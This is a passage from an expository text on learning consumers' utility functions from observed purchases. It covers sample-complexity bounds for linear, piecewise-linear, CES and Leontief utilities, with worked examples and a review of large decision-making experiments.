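An analyst with 300 choices can therefore fit expected utility with ten states, but Choquet expected utility with only about four. With ten states, 300 choices are far too few for the Choquet theory, and some questionnaires of 252 questions could never refute it, whatever the answers. Max-min needs a further restriction. For example, its VC dimension is finite if the region is a polygon with a fixed maximum number of corners. Counting a theory's parameters is not a reliable way to judge how many choices it needs, since Basu and Echenique note that some theories with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension.

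### Values for sets of items

Other purchases involve whole items, such as a flight, a hotel room and a ski pass, and what a buyer would pay for one may depend on which others she gets. With d items there are 2^d possible sets. In *Learning Valuation Functions*, Balcan, Constantin and colleagues (2011) study how well a learner can estimate the value of a new set after seeing a random sample of sets with their exact values. Choices usually reveal less than exact values do. They count an estimate as correct to within a factor α if the true value lies between the estimate and α times the estimate.

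They study two broad classes. A subadditive valuation never gives two sets together more value than the sum of their separate values, so the items don't complement each other. An XOS valuation is the highest of several simple sums. A traveler who can visit only one place might add up the value of the attractions at each destination and take the highest total. For both classes, the smallest α that a learner can guarantee is about √d, up to logarithmic factors, when the sample size grows no faster than some fixed power of d. With 100 items, √d is 10, so a set worth $100 might get an estimate of only $10.

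The proof that no method can do much better also uses shattering. Take 10,000 items and an enormous collection of sets, each with about 100 items, such that any two sets share at most nine. Some of these sets are a buyer's favorites, and she values any bundle at the largest number of items it shares with a favorite. Her favorites are worth about 100 each, while the other sets in the collection are worth at most nine. The learner can't infer from the value of one set whether another is a favorite, so its estimate for a set it hasn't seen must allow for both 9 and 100, which differ by a factor of 11. As d grows, the number of such sets grows faster than any power of d, so a sample of reasonable size misses nearly all of them.

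The √d limits also hold when the learner sees only the buyer's choices to accept or reject a quoted price for each set. Gross substitutes is a narrower class, popular with economists, in which a higher price for one item never makes the buyer want less of another. Even this class can't be learned to within a factor much below the cube root of d.

Learning is much easier when the alternatives are small. If every destination has at most R attractions, a simple method is accurate to within a factor of about R, however many destinations there are. It gives each attraction the lowest value of any sampled destination that has it, then gives a new destination the highest value among its attractions.

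### Testing an assumed class

An analyst who chooses a class should check that it fits the person, but passing a test means little if the data couldn't have failed it. The constant-price shopper is an extreme case. If only her budget varies, GARP holds whatever she buys, so ten years of receipts provide no evidence that she maximizes utility. Economists have often measured the power of such tests by how often they would reject someone who chose at random, but few real people choose that way, and there are many other ways to be irrational.

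Gauthier and colleagues use learning theory to avoid having to choose a class of utility functions. They assume that the person's true demand, rational or not, is smooth, meaning that it satisfies a Lipschitz condition with a known L. With enough observations, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every smooth demand function that fits the observed choices is within ε of the true one. In that case, if the true demand is further than ε from every function in a class of smooth demand functions, no function in the class fits the choices and the test rejects it. If the true demand is in the class, an exact test such as GARP never rejects it. Enough observations to learn smooth demand are therefore also enough to test any class of smooth demand functions.

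An analyst with a fixed number of receipts can also calculate how far from the class a shopper could be and still have a good chance of passing. If the shopper passes, the analyst should conclude something like "her purchases are probably within this distance of what some utility maximizer would buy".

For some classes, an exact test takes too long to compute. For these, Gauthier and colleagues propose fitting any smooth demand function to the record and calculating how badly it breaks a condition that defines the class. The analyst rejects the class if the violation is larger than estimation error could explain. This test wrongly rejects a true class with probability at most δ.

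These guarantees require the huge samples that smooth demand needs. They also depend on L and the distribution of prices, which analysts seldom know, and Gauthier and colleagues present them mainly as proof that such tests exist. Their simulations are more encouraging. They disturbed the demand of 500 simulated shoppers choosing among four goods, in a way that no utility function could produce, and looked for the smallest sample that detected at least 90% of the shoppers. Small disturbances took many observations to detect when the assumed class was all utility maximizers, but only a modest number when it was expected utility. Large disturbances took few observations to detect under every class they tried. The simulated prices varied more than real ones usually do, so real tests would probably need more data.

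### Which classes fit real people

The largest experiment on this question compares classes of utility functions by how well they predict choices between gambles with stated odds. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, analyzed 9,831 choice problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. According to *SimBench* (2025), the full dataset, choices13k, comes from 14,711 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and averages 17 responses per question. One problem offers a choice between a gamble with a 95% chance of winning $26 and a 5% chance of losing $1, and a gamble with a 95% chance of winning $21 and a 5% chance of winning $23.

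Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network for each class of theory, building the assumptions of the class into the network's structure. The network for expected utility, for example, could learn any utility function for money but had to weight it by the stated probabilities. They trained the networks on about 9,000 problems and tested them on about 1,000 others. The last column shows how often each class correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

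| Class | What it allows | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility for money | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Also any distortion of the probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility functions and two distortions, blended according to the problem | 84.15% |
| Context-dependent | Anything, including a gamble's value changing with the alternative | 84.81% |

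The best class depended on the amount of data. Cumulative prospect theory, a stricter modern variant, forecast better than the version of prospect theory in the table when there were as few problems as in earlier experiments, but worse when there were more. BEAST, a psychological model that combines average payoffs with simulated mental sampling, forecast best on small samples but fell behind the unrestricted network on larger ones. Expected utility with a learned utility function needed about a quarter of the data to outperform the formulas economists had proposed. The mixture of theories forecast about as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data.

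An analyst with a few hundred observations may therefore do best with a restrictive class that is known to be wrong. No amount of data removes the errors of such a class, but in a small sample they can be smaller than the errors a flexible class makes by fitting noise, which shrink as data accumulate. In this experiment, even the unrestricted network gained only 3.4 percentage points over expected utility. That gain is still evidence against utility functions as a full description of people, because the context-dependent class includes choosers with cyclic preferences, which no utility function allows. The forecasts also concern the majority of a group, and one person's choices may follow a different pattern.

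Some of the flexible network's advantage may be specific to this dataset. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested such networks on data from laboratory experiments. The context-dependent network trained on choices13k had a mean squared error of 0.0133 on new problems from the same source and 0.0201 on laboratory problems. The error of a network trained on laboratory data rose more, from 0.0053 on laboratory problems to 0.0277 on choices13k. They suspected that online workers guess more often, and when they added guessing and random error to the laboratory network, its error on choices13k fell to 0.0153. Careless answers thus seem to explain more than half of that network's increase in error, and a flexible class trained on such answers will learn the effects of carelessness as well as people's preferences.

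Theory also remains useful when data is plentiful. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, by Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, presents BEAST-GB, which feeds BEAST's predictions and related psychological measures into a standard machine-learning method. BEAST-GB outperforms deep learning even on large datasets. In two-player games, however, *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), found that a neural network trained on more than 90,000 decisions outperformed the leading theories.

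People may not be computing anything like a utility. In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) tested whether a few simple rules, such as "pick the gamble with the better most likely payoff", organize people's choices more neatly than a fitted utility model. In a dataset of 686 people who each made 400 to 560 choices, the rules did so for 61.5% of people when compared with cumulative prospect theory and for 52.9% when compared with BEAST. The first figure dropped to 23% when Seror also allowed for chance in which problems each person saw, and the pattern was weaker in two smaller datasets.

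The way a choice is presented also affects what people choose. Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, asked 2,634 people which of two customers to target with a promotion, given each customer's chance of buying before and after it. Half of them also saw the resulting odds of zero, one or two sales. Everyone could have calculated those odds from the numbers they were given, yet displaying them changed people's choices substantially. A utility function defined only on outcomes and their odds can't represent that difference, so one learned from the first group's choices could predict the second group's badly, no matter how many choices it was learned from.

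## Counting observations for a linear utility

A linear utility function gives each good a fixed value per unit and adds up the values: U(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …, with one term for each of the d goods. The shopper who valued coffee at 3 and tea at 2 had such a function. With two goods there is one ratio of values to learn, and with d goods there are d − 1. In the earliest result, the number of observations needed grew with the square of d. Later work reduced it to a multiple of d, and no method can do better.

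The standard version of the problem limits the shopper to one unit of each good, so each quantity is the fraction of that unit she buys, from 0 to 1. It also assumes that every good is worth something to her, that she never makes a mistake, and that ties between bundles have probability zero.

### How a linear buyer spends her money

She ranks the goods by value per dollar, buys all there is of the best one, then all of the next, and so on until her money runs out. No other bundle is better, because if she spent money on good k while some of good j, which gives more value per dollar, was still available, moving m dollars from k to j would raise her utility by m(aⱼ/pⱼ − aₖ/pₖ). She therefore buys at most one good in part, the one on which her money runs out.

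Suppose three goods are worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to her. They cost $0.50, $0.20 and $0.40, and she has $0.50. A dollar gets her 1 unit of utility from good 1, 1.5 from good 2 and 0.5 from good 3. She buys all of good 2 for $0.20 and spends the other $0.30 on 0.6 of good 1, so her bundle is (0.6, 1, 0).

An observer who sees only the prices and the bundle can reason backward. She bought a larger share of good 2 than of good 1, so good 2 must give her at least as much per dollar. That means a₂/0.2 ≥ a₁/0.5, so a₂/a₁ is at least 0.4. She also bought more of good 1 than of good 3, so a₃/a₁ is at most 0.8. The next week the prices are $0.40, $0.30 and $0.10, she has $0.40, and she buys (0.75, 0, 1). Together the two weeks give these bounds:

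| Ratio of values | True ratio | After one week | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 2 to good 1 | 0.6 | At least 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.75 |
| Good 3 to good 1 | 0.4 | At most 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.8 |
| Good 3 to good 2 | 0.67 | At most 2 | 0.33 to 2 |

If she buys all of two goods, or none of either, the observer learns nothing about the ratio of their values. The observer therefore learns nothing about any of the ratios from a week in which she can afford everything.

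### Bounding every pair of values

The algorithm of Zadimoghaddam and Roth fills in a table like this one for every pair of goods, starting with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of infinity on each ratio aᵢ/aⱼ. When the shopper buys more of good i than of good j, it raises the lower bound to pᵢ/pⱼ if that is higher. When she buys less of i than of j, it lowers the upper bound to pᵢ/pⱼ if that is lower. It forecasts a purchase by finding any list of values that satisfies all the bounds and computing what a shopper with those values would buy. Linear programming can find such a list quickly because each bound is a linear inequality.

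The proof repeats the argument about the coffee drinker's switching point, once for each end of each interval. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs of goods, so there are d(d − 1) ends, which is fewer than d². As before, δ is both the error rate and the failure probability.

1. Take a pair of goods i and j. Just below the true ratio aᵢ/aⱼ, mark off a stretch of price ratios such that, with probability δ/d², a new observation has pᵢ/pⱼ in the stretch and the shopper buys more of i than of j. Mark off a matching stretch just above the true ratio for the cases in which she buys more of j. (If there is too little probability on one side to do this, that end can't cause many errors anyway.)
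2. A single observation of this kind moves the bound into the stretch. All N observations fail to do so with probability (1 − δ/d²)^N, which is at most δ/d² once N ≥ (d²/δ) ln(d²/δ).
3. Adding up these chances over fewer than d² ends shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every bound is inside its stretch.
4. A forecast can then go wrong only if the new price ratio of some pair falls between a bound and the true ratio, and she buys unequal amounts of the two goods. This has probability at most δ/d² for each end, so the error rate is below δ.

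With 10 goods and δ at 5%, the formula gives about 15,200 observations. With 100 goods it gives about 2.4 million.

These numbers are too high because the proof treats the ends as unrelated. In the table above, the last row follows from the other two, because dividing the bounds on a₃/a₁ by those on a₂/a₁ gives 0.33 to 2. In general, d − 1 ratios determine the rest.

Counting differently shows that far fewer observations are enough for the same algorithm. With d goods, N observations give Nd(d − 1)/2 comparisons between the ratio of two goods' values and the ratio of their prices. Each comparison cuts the space of possible values with a plane, and all the lists of values in one piece imply the same purchases. The number of pieces grows only about as fast as (Nd)^(d−1). By a theorem that Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989, about 6,500 observations are therefore enough for 10 goods, for any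 method whose values fit every observation.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth knew that the number of observations must grow at least in proportion to d, and asked where between d and d² the true growth rate lies. They also describe a method whose count grows only in proportion to d, apart from logarithmic factors, but the shopper has to do much more. She must accept or reject bundles that the learner proposes, and when she rejects one, she must name every pair of goods in which one gives her clearly more value per dollar than the other. The count also grows with 1/δ³, so for 10 goods and a δ of 5% it is 80,000 before the logarithmic factors.

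### Demand as a multiple-choice question

Balcan and colleagues answered the question by treating each purchase as the answer to a multiple-choice question. The prices and budget pose the question. The possible answers are the bundles that use up the budget and include at most one good in part. The shopper's first week offered five such bundles:

| Bundle | Utility | What her choice of (0.6, 1, 0) over it implies |
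|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 1, 0) | 0.60 | |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | a₂ > 0.4a₁ |
| (0, 1, 0.75) | 0.45 | a₃ < 0.8a₁ |
| (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.35 | Nothing new |
| (0.2, 0, 1) | 0.30 | Nothing new |

The utility of a bundle is the sum of each good's quantity times its value to her, which is the inner product of the quantities and her values. She picks the answer with the highest inner product. Learning theorists call a set of such rules a d-dimensional linear class. More generally, a fixed formula turns each question and answer into d numbers, and each rule in the class has d weights and picks the answer whose numbers have the highest inner product with those weights. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, had just worked out how much data such classes need, whatever the questions are about.

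Subtracting a rejected bundle from the chosen one gives a vector z, which must have a positive inner product with the person's values. The multiclass support vector machine finds the shortest weight vector w whose inner product with every z, across all observations, is at least 1. When each choice is between two bundles, this is the ordinary support vector machine for pairwise comparisons.

With only the first week's data, the machine would give good 3 a negative value, because nothing in the data rules that out. The analyst can prevent this by also requiring every weight to be at least 1. The solution is then (2.92, 2.17, 1), or (0.48, 0.36, 0.16) after rescaling the values to sum to 1. This is close to the true values of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but getting this close after one observation is mostly luck.

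The number of possible bundles can grow exponentially with the number of goods, so a program can't check them all. It only needs to check the second-best bundle under the weights it is trying out, since no other rejected bundle has higher utility under those weights. Balcan and colleagues prove that moving money between just two goods is enough to turn the best bundle into the second-best. One of the two is always the good on which the shopper's money runs out or, if it runs out exactly between two goods, the next in line. That leaves at most d candidates. The example has two candidates. Moving money from good 2 to good 1 gives (1, 0, 0), and moving it from good 1 to good 3 gives (0, 1, 0.75).

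### Rebuilding the answer from d observations

The weights that this method finds depend on very few of the observations. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz prove this as follows:

1. Collect the vectors z from all N observations. The shopper's true values have a positive inner product with each of them, so they all lie on the same side of a plane through the origin, and no weighted average of them is zero.
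2. Let w be the shortest of all their weighted averages. It has a positive inner product with every z, because otherwise mixing in a little more of that z would make it shorter. Shoppers with values w would therefore make all N purchases.
3. Since w is the average closest to the origin, it lies on the boundary of the region that the averages fill. By a theorem of Carathéodory, at most d of the vectors are then enough to produce w, and they come from at most d observations.
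4. Discard all the other observations. The shortest average of the remaining vectors is still w.

Balcan and colleagues show that this w points in the same direction as the support vector machine's solution, though its length may differ. The argument still holds if the weights must be positive. That requirement adds d vectors, but they require no observations because the analyst knows them in advance.

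A compression scheme is a method that can rebuild its answer from a few of the observations, and its size is the number of observations it needs. Here the size is d. With 10 goods and 1,000 observations, 10 observations determine the values, and those values pass a test on the other 990.

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth turned this idea into a guarantee in 1986. Fix d of the observations in advance, and suppose that the rule they produce errs on more than a fraction ε of new cases. It fits all the other observations with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−d). The analyst doesn't fix the d observations in advance, so the proof has to allow for every possible set of d, and multiplies this probability by the number of such sets. Requiring the result to be at most δ gives the bound in Balcan and colleagues:

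N = O((d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε).

For 10 goods, with ε and δ both at 5%, this comes to about 660 observations if the unknown constant is one. Solving the inequality with all its constants included gives 1,147.

### A lower bound

The proof that d is necessary uses the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to questions with more than two possible answers. The class shatters a set of questions if we can fix two different answers to each question so that, for every way of picking one of the two for each question, some member of the class gives exactly the picked answers. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

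For linear utilities it is at least d − 1. Let good 1 be worth 1 to the shopper, and let each of the other goods be worth either 2 or ½. Test each of the others with its own price list, on which good 1 and the tested good cost $1, everything else costs $10, and she has $1 to spend. The $10 goods give her at most 0.2 units of utility per dollar, so she ignores them. She buys the tested good if it is worth 2 and good 1 if it is worth ½. The values of the d − 1 tested goods can be any combination of 2 and ½, so her purchases can follow any of the 2^(d−1) patterns. (The original proof in Balcan and colleagues uses 2 and 1. When the tested good is worth 1, she is indifferent and either forecast would count as correct, so ½ is the safer choice.)

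Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the Natarajan dimension of a d-dimensional linear class is never more than d, so for linear utilities it is d − 1 or d. A theorem that goes back to Balas Natarajan in 1989 then implies that every method needs at least a constant times

(d − 1 + log(1/δ))/ε

observations, or 240 for 10 goods if the constant is one.

With 10 goods, the same price lists imply that no method can guarantee the target with fewer than 88 observations. Suppose each of the nine lists comes up with probability just over 5%, the shopper can afford everything in all other weeks, and coin flips set the values of the tested goods. A learner who has not yet seen one of the lists can only guess what the shopper will buy, and a single wrong guess puts the error rate above 5%. After 87 observations, the chance of at least one wrong guess is still slightly more than 5%.

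### Removing the last logarithm

Balcan and colleagues summarize their result as d/ε, but their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log(1/ε), which is about 3 when ε is 5%. Bousquet and colleagues later removed this factor for yes-or-no answers with a theorem about stable compression schemes, in which discarding observations outside the selected few never changes the resulting rule. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, also apply the theorem only to yes-or-no answers, but they state it for answers of any kind.

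The scheme for shoppers is stable because, as long as the selected observations remain, w is still one of the averages, and discarding other vectors can't create a shorter one. The theorem therefore applies to linear utilities, which need O((d + log(1/δ))/ε) observations, the same as for pairwise comparisons. This matches the lower bound up to a constant.

Stability helps because it leaves far fewer cases to allow for. If the N observations are divided into 2d equal blocks, the d selected observations lie in at most d of them. Some half of the blocks therefore contains all the selected observations, and by stability that half alone produces w. The other N/2 observations are a fresh test of w. For 10 goods, there are 184,756 ways to choose half of the blocks, however large N is. The older argument had to allow for about 10²⁴ ways to choose the 10 selected observations from 1,147. With ε and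 δ at 5%, 600 observations are enough by this calculation. The slightly rounded formula in Hanneke and Kontorovich gives 695.

The number of observations needed drops to 199 if we require only an average error rate of 5%, without the 95% confidence. When we set aside one of N + 1 observations at random and forecast it from the other N, the forecast can be wrong only if that observation is among the d selected ones. The probability of this is at most d/(N + 1).

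Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, removes the logarithm for every other class as well. The paper proves that a class with DS dimension D needs at most 9.64(D + log(2/δ))/ε observations, which settles a conjecture that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz made in 2014. The DS dimension is the size of the largest set of questions for which the class contains a finite group of rules such that, for each rule in the group and each question in the set, another rule in the group answers that question differently and all the other questions in the set the same way.

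This matters most for classes without a small stable compression scheme. The support vector machine remains the better choice for linear utilities, because the general method takes a majority vote among many predictors. Its forecasts therefore may not fit any single utility function, and the predictors are usually slow to compute.

### What the hidden constants do

The table shows the results for 10 goods, with ε and δ both at 5%. The last column comes from carrying out each proof with explicit numbers.

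| Result | Formula | With constants set to one | From the proof itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs algorithm | (d²/δ) ln(d²/δ) | 15,200 | 15,200 |
| Support vector machine, by compression | (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε | 660 | 1,147 |
| Support vector machine, by stable compression | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε | 260 | 600 |
| Minimum for any method | (d − 1 + ln(1/δ))/ε | 240 | 88 |

Setting the constants to one makes the upper bounds for the support vector machine too low and the lower bound too high. The number of observations needed could be anywhere from 88 to 600, a much wider range than the 240 to 260 those constants give. An analyst who needs the guarantee should plan for 600. The formulas are more reliable for comparing cases of different sizes. With 100 goods instead of 10, the stable-compression argument requires about 5,600 observations, roughly nine times as many, while the all-pairs formula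 requires 160 times as many.

### Other purchases with the same count

The argument requires only that the shopper pick the answer with the highest inner product, so Balcan and colleagues can extend it to other situations. The count stays the same when prices include volume discounts and when goods come only in whole units, but finding the best bundle can then take much longer, so the method may be too slow to use. The count is also the same for learning how a shopper would rank all d goods by value per dollar, instead of only what she would buy. With more data, a compression scheme also gives a guarantee for shoppers whose choices don't always fit a linear utility. A seller who can set the prices can learn the values exactly.

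All these counts assume that prices come from a fixed distribution. Research on online inverse linear optimization drops that assumption. The learner sees one choice at a time, from options that can change in any way, and tries to keep the total regret over all rounds small. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that total regret must be at least proportional to d in the worst case, since the learner has d numbers to estimate. It also cites a 2021 upper bound that stays finite however many rounds there are but grows exponentially with d log d, so it is of little practical use when there are many goods.

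## Counting observations for separable, constant-elasticity and Leontief utilities

A linear utility gives the tenth ounce of coffee the same value as the first, and lets any good replace any other at a fixed rate. Real shoppers value a good less as they get more of it, and some goods are useless without others. Economists have standard utility functions for these cases, and learning one takes anywhere from one observation to millions, depending on the function.

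| Class | Utility of a bundle x | Example | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable piecewise-linear | U₁(x₁) + … + U_d(x_d), where each term is a chain of at most κ straight segments, each flatter than the last | The first two coffees of the day are worth more than the next two | Substitutes |
| Separable concave | The same sum, with smooth curves that flatten | Each further minute of a phone call is worth a little less | Substitutes |
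| Constant elasticity of substitution (CES) | (a₁x₁^ρ + … + a_d x_d^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below 1 | Bus and train rides (ρ above 0), food and shelter (ρ below 0) | Substitutes if ρ is above 0, complements if it is below |
| Leontief | The smallest of x₁/a₁, …, x_d/a_d | Punch made from syrup, juice and water in fixed proportions | Perfect complements |

Goods are substitutes here if more of one can make up for having none of another, and complements if it can't. CES utilities are linear when ρ is 1, and as ρ falls toward minus infinity, the shopper buys goods in proportions closer and closer to fixed.

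### Splitting goods into segments

Suppose a shopper's first 4 ounces of coffee each week are worth 3 per ounce and any more are worth 1. Her first 4 ounces of tea are worth 2 per ounce and any more are worth 0.8. Coffee costs $2 an ounce, tea costs $1, and she has $14. We can treat each segment as a good of its own:

| Segment | Value per ounce | Value per dollar | Ounces she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
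| First 4 oz of tea | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| First 4 oz of coffee | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Further tea | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Further coffee | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

She buys the segments in descending order of value per dollar, just as a buyer with linear utility buys goods. Each good's second segment is worth less per ounce than its first, so she never starts the second before finishing the first. Her 4 ounces of coffee and 6 of tea split across the four segments as (4, 0, 4, 2), and her utility is the inner product of these amounts with the segments' slopes, (3, 1, 2, 0.8).

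A piecewise-linear utility over d goods is therefore a linear utility over κd segments. Balcan and colleagues use this to carry over their result for linear utilities, with κd in place of d:

N = O((κd log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε).

Their algorithm also works here, because there are still only about d candidates for the second-best bundle. The stable compression argument also applies and removes the log(1/ε) factor. With ten goods, three segments per good, and ε and δ both at 5%, the algorithm requires 1,680 observations, compared with 600 for a linear utility.

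No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The learner can price one good so that its first few segments are clear bargains, and give the shopper just enough money to reach the next one. Whether she keeps buying that good or switches to good 1 depends on the slope of that next segment, and reveals almost nothing about the others. There are κ(d − 1) such tests, and any combination of outcomes is possible.

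The reduction works only if the analyst knows where each segment ends. Otherwise 6 ounces of tea might be 4 plus 2 or 5 plus 1, and the analyst could not tell which split to use. The obstacle is mainly computational. Each observation cuts the 2κd-dimensional space of possible slopes and lengths with at most about (κd)² planes. By the same counting argument that improved the bound for the all-pairs algorithm, any slopes and lengths that fit the data will forecast well once N is proportional to κd, apart from logarithmic factors.

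Balcan and colleagues give no fast way to learn the segments' slopes and lengths together from passive data. Exact receipts help, because in each purchase the quantity of every good but one is at the end of a segment. If the same quantity of a good appears on two receipts with different prices, it is almost certainly the end of a segment.

### Smooth curves on a grid

A smooth curve has a different slope at every point, so a finite list of slopes can only approximate it. Zadimoghaddam and Roth track the slope at k + 1 evenly spaced quantities of each good (0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1).

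Suppose k = 10 and a shopper buys 0.37 of the coffee and 0.62 of the tea when coffee costs twice as much. At these quantities the last dollar spent on each good must add the same utility, so coffee's slope at 0.37 is twice tea's slope at 0.62. Slopes only fall as quantities rise, so coffee's slope at 0.3 is at least twice tea's slope at 0.7, and coffee's slope at 0.4 is at most twice tea's slope at 0.6. The algorithm collects such bounds on ratios between grid slopes from each purchase, just as the all-pairs algorithm collects bounds on ratios between values.

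To forecast a purchase, the algorithm looks for a grid point for each good such that the bounds justify buying up to that point and the budget can't cover one more step of every good. It then spends the remaining money on equal amounts of the goods that aren't yet used up.

The number of observations is

N = O((d(k + 2))² ln((d(k + 2))²/δ)/δ),

which is the all-pairs formula with d(k + 2) slopes in place of d values. The grid needs

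k ≥ (2Q/ε) × (largest ratio of budget to price),

where Q is the greatest curvature (the size of the second derivative) of any of the curves. Here ε is a tolerance, not an error rate. A forecast succeeds if its utility is within ε of the best possible, or if it falls short of her true purchase by at most ε in every good. It fails with probability at most 2δ, which covers both unrepresentative data and an awkward new case.

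For example, suppose x units of either of two goods are worth x − x²/2 to her, so that Q is 1, and her budget is never more than twice the price of the cheaper good. A tolerance of 0.05 then requires k = 80. With δ at 5% and the constant left out, the formula gives 7.1 million observations for two goods and 221 million for ten goods with the same grid.

Halving the tolerance or doubling the curvature doubles k and roughly quadruples the number of observations. A single very cheap good can increase the number just as much, because it raises the largest ratio of budget to price. The theorem doesn't cover the piecewise-linear class, since a corner between two segments has no finite curvature. As with linear utilities, the proof treats every pair of slopes as unrelated, so these numbers are probably far too high.

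### Constant elasticity with a known exponent

With a CES utility, a 1% change in relative prices changes the ratio of the quantities bought by about 1/(1 − ρ) percent, or 2% if ρ is ½. When ρ is positive, the bundle with the highest utility also has the highest a₁x₁^ρ + … + a_d x_d^ρ. An analyst who knows ρ can calculate each x_j^ρ, so this sum is linear in the shopper's unknown weights a_j. Balcan and colleagues conclude that learning this class takes no more observations than learning linear utilities, which is O(d/ε) ignoring logarithmic factors.

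The proof needs repair because it relies on the support vector machine, which requires a fixed margin between the chosen bundle and every rejected one. There is no such margin for a CES shopper, who could always have bought a slightly different bundle with almost the same utility.

A simpler method avoids the problem. If she buys some but not all of the available unit of both good i and good j, then

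a_i/a_j = (p_i/p_j) × (x_i/x_j)^(1−ρ).

If she buys all of good i but only part of good j, the left side is at least as large as the right. These conditions are linear in the weights, so linear programming can find weights that satisfy all of them. The counting argument then guarantees good forecasts once N is proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. This method is fast and works for both positive and negative exponents, while Balcan and colleagues state their theorem only for positive exponents and don't claim a fast algorithm.

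The equation also shows how much one purchase can reveal. Suppose ρ is ½, coffee and tea both cost $1 a unit, and a shopper with $0.50 buys 0.4 units of coffee and 0.1 units of tea. This purchase is enough to show that the ratio of her coffee weight to her tea weight is exactly √4 = 2. With any number of goods, one interior bundle, which contains some but not all of each good, determines the ratios of all the weights. But if the shopper had $1.50, she would buy all of the available coffee and half of the tea, which shows only that the ratio is at least √2.

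Balcan and colleagues prove O(d/ε) only as an upper bound, and for some distributions it is much too high. If she can never afford all of any good, one observation is enough. But in the worst case the number of observations grows in proportion to d. Suppose goods 1 and j cost $1 each, everything else is nearly free, and she has $1 more than the cheap goods cost. She buys all of the cheap goods and divides the dollar between the other two, which reveals a_j/a₁ and almost nothing else.

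With ten goods there are nine such price lists. With ε and δ at 5%, the argument that gave a minimum of 88 observations for a linear utility gives 101 here. The minimum is higher because a learner that has not seen a price list could guess the linear shopper's purchase half the time, but has practically no chance of guessing a missing ratio exactly.

Forecasts of her purchases depend heavily on the exponent. The next table gives forecasts of what she will buy with $0.50 when the price of coffee doubles, starting from the same purchase of 0.4 of the coffee and 0.1 of the tea.

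| Assumed ρ | Implied ratio of weights | Forecast coffee | Forecast tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.496 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| −1 | 16 | 0.212 | 0.075 |

All three exponents fit the first purchase perfectly. A second interior purchase at different relative prices would distinguish them, and a learner who sets the prices can easily arrange one. Later work has often kept the exponent fixed. For example, *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences* (2020) tests a learner that updates its estimate after each purchase, using CES shoppers with a fixed exponent and 50 goods.

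### Fixed proportions

A Leontief shopper's utility is the easiest to learn. Suppose she makes punch from syrup, juice and water. Extra syrup is useless without more juice and water, so she buys the three in the proportions of her recipe. Prices affect only how much punch she can make.

If all three ingredients cost $1 a unit and she has $0.50, she might buy (0.1, 0.15, 0.25). The weights sum to 1, so dividing each quantity by the total of 0.5 gives the exact weights, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The learner can now predict every future purchase. If the prices change to $1, $2 and $4, a full unit of punch costs 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = $2.80. With $0.70 she will make a quarter of a unit and buy (0.05, 0.075, 0.125).

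One observation is enough for any number of goods, any error rate and any failure probability, as long as she buys something.

### Choices and stated values

Balcan and colleagues compare learning from a shopper's purchases with learning from stated utilities. In the second setting, the learner sees random bundles with their exact utilities and must predict the utility of new ones. The table leaves out logarithms and constants.

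| Class | Observed choices | Stated values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d/ε | d/ε |
| Piecewise-linear, known segment lengths | κd/ε | κd/ε |
| CES, known exponent | d/ε | d/ε |
| Leontief | 1 | d/ε |

For Leontief utilities, stated values are the worse data. Suppose the punch maker reports that (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a utility of 1. The learner can infer that no weight is above 0.5 and that at least one equals 0.5, but not which one, because the utility depends only on the ingredient that runs out first. If she then reports that (0.1, 0.6, 0.6) has a utility of 0.5, the learner can infer that syrup's weight is at most 0.2. It needs another report, on a bundle that is short of juice, to lower the upper limit on juice's weight to 0.3.

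Balcan and colleagues' algorithm keeps the lowest upper bound it has seen for each weight. A forecast can go wrong only when the bound for some ingredient is still too high to predict the new report. As with the coffee drinker's switching point, we can mark off a stretch just above each true weight, this time with probability ε/d. All d bounds fall inside their stretches, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

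N ≥ (d/ε) ln(d/δ).

For ten ingredients, with ε and δ at 5%, that is 1,060 reports, compared with one purchase. A better algorithm could not reduce this to a few, because if the reports rarely concern bundles that are short of a particular ingredient, the learner has to wait for a report that does.

With linear utilities, by contrast, stated values are more informative than purchases when the bundles are varied. Each stated value gives an exact equation in the d unknown coefficients, so d reports on linearly independent bundles determine them all, while each purchase gives only inequalities. The two entries in the table are the same because they allow for the worst distribution of bundles, in which informative bundles are rare. Stated values are similarly informative for CES utilities, since raising a stated utility to the power ρ gives a linear equation.

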